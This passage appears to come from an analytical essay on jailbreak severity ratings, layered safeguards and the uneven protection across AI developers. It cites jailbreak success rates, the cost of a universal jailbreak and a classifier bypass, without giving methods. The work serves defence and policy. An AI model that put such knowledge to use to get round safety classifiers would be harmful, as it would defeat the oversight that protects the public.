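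The same jailbreak's score can change over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have been severe. Today every security scanner detects it, so the capability gain would be zero. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5 would presumably also be CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything it had revealed. Government officials might still have disagreed, since the scale doesn't specify how to score things that a method might do but nobody has tried.

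The criteria match the risk calculation above fairly well. Capability gain and breadth affect how much the model helps, and the other two affect how long evasion takes. But adding scores is a crude substitute for that calculation. For example, a powerful universal jailbreak known only to one trusted researcher scores zero for discoverability, even though it could become an emergency as soon as it leaks.

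The Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system in November 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. The Forum's system grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, much like Anthropic's draft. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two decades of CVSS and in EPSS, a later system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. Companies adopted EPSS alongside CVSS because a flaw can be severe without anyone exploiting it. Jailbreak ratings will probably need a similar supplement. The ratings also cover only reported jailbreaks, so a developer with few severe reports may have strong safeguards or may have had few people looking for jailbreaks.

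### More layers, or a better-guarded industry?

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI conclude from the failures that safeguards should still work when one layer fails, as an aircraft can still land after losing an engine. They recommend checking requests, the model's reasoning and its answers, using both the text and the model's internal signals. Their test results partly support this. None of the 1,500 prepared attacks was universal for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, and Anthropic and OpenAI both run several kinds of safeguard. But a new layer helps only if it catches harmful requests that the existing layers miss, and each layer can add false alarms.

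Timm and colleagues don't claim that layers alone make a model safe. They distinguish their Minimal Standard from a full safety case, which would include its own study of likely attackers. Their tests left out Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which got past the classifier on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 nearly every time. Anthropic may have improved the classifier before Opus 4.8, but a model could clearly meet the Minimal Standard and still be vulnerable to the strongest known attack.

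A more basic objection is that attackers don't have to use the best-guarded model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes this point in its subtitle, "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". In FAR.AI's July tests, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost about $58 on average. The gap between developers remained in November, when Gray Swan's attacks on chemical weapons safeguards succeeded about four times as often against Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra.

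Suppose a second company in the invented example offers an equally capable model with a public universal jailbreak. Attackers would use that model, and 13.4% of them would persist long enough to finish the project, no matter how good the first company's classifiers were. If the second model were less capable and the project took 2,000 hours with it, the share would fall to 1.8%. Strong safeguards at one company therefore help most when its model is much more capable than those with weak safeguards.

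A safety case measures the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If that includes a competitor's poorly guarded model, almost any new model of similar ability adds little risk, and each company could justify weak safeguards by pointing to the others. Capability gain in the severity scale has the same problem, since a jailbreak scores lower when other available models can do the same thing. Clymer and colleagues avoid this by comparing the guarded model with a world in which no AI assistant is available.

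Defenders of layered safeguards can fairly reply that even a temporary delay is valuable. While only well-guarded models can do something dangerous, people have time to prepare. Clymer and colleagues mention using AI to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure, which would reduce the damage from cyberattacks whichever model the attacker used. This is a good argument for strong classifiers on the most capable models, but it depends on someone making those preparations before a less careful developer builds an equally capable model.
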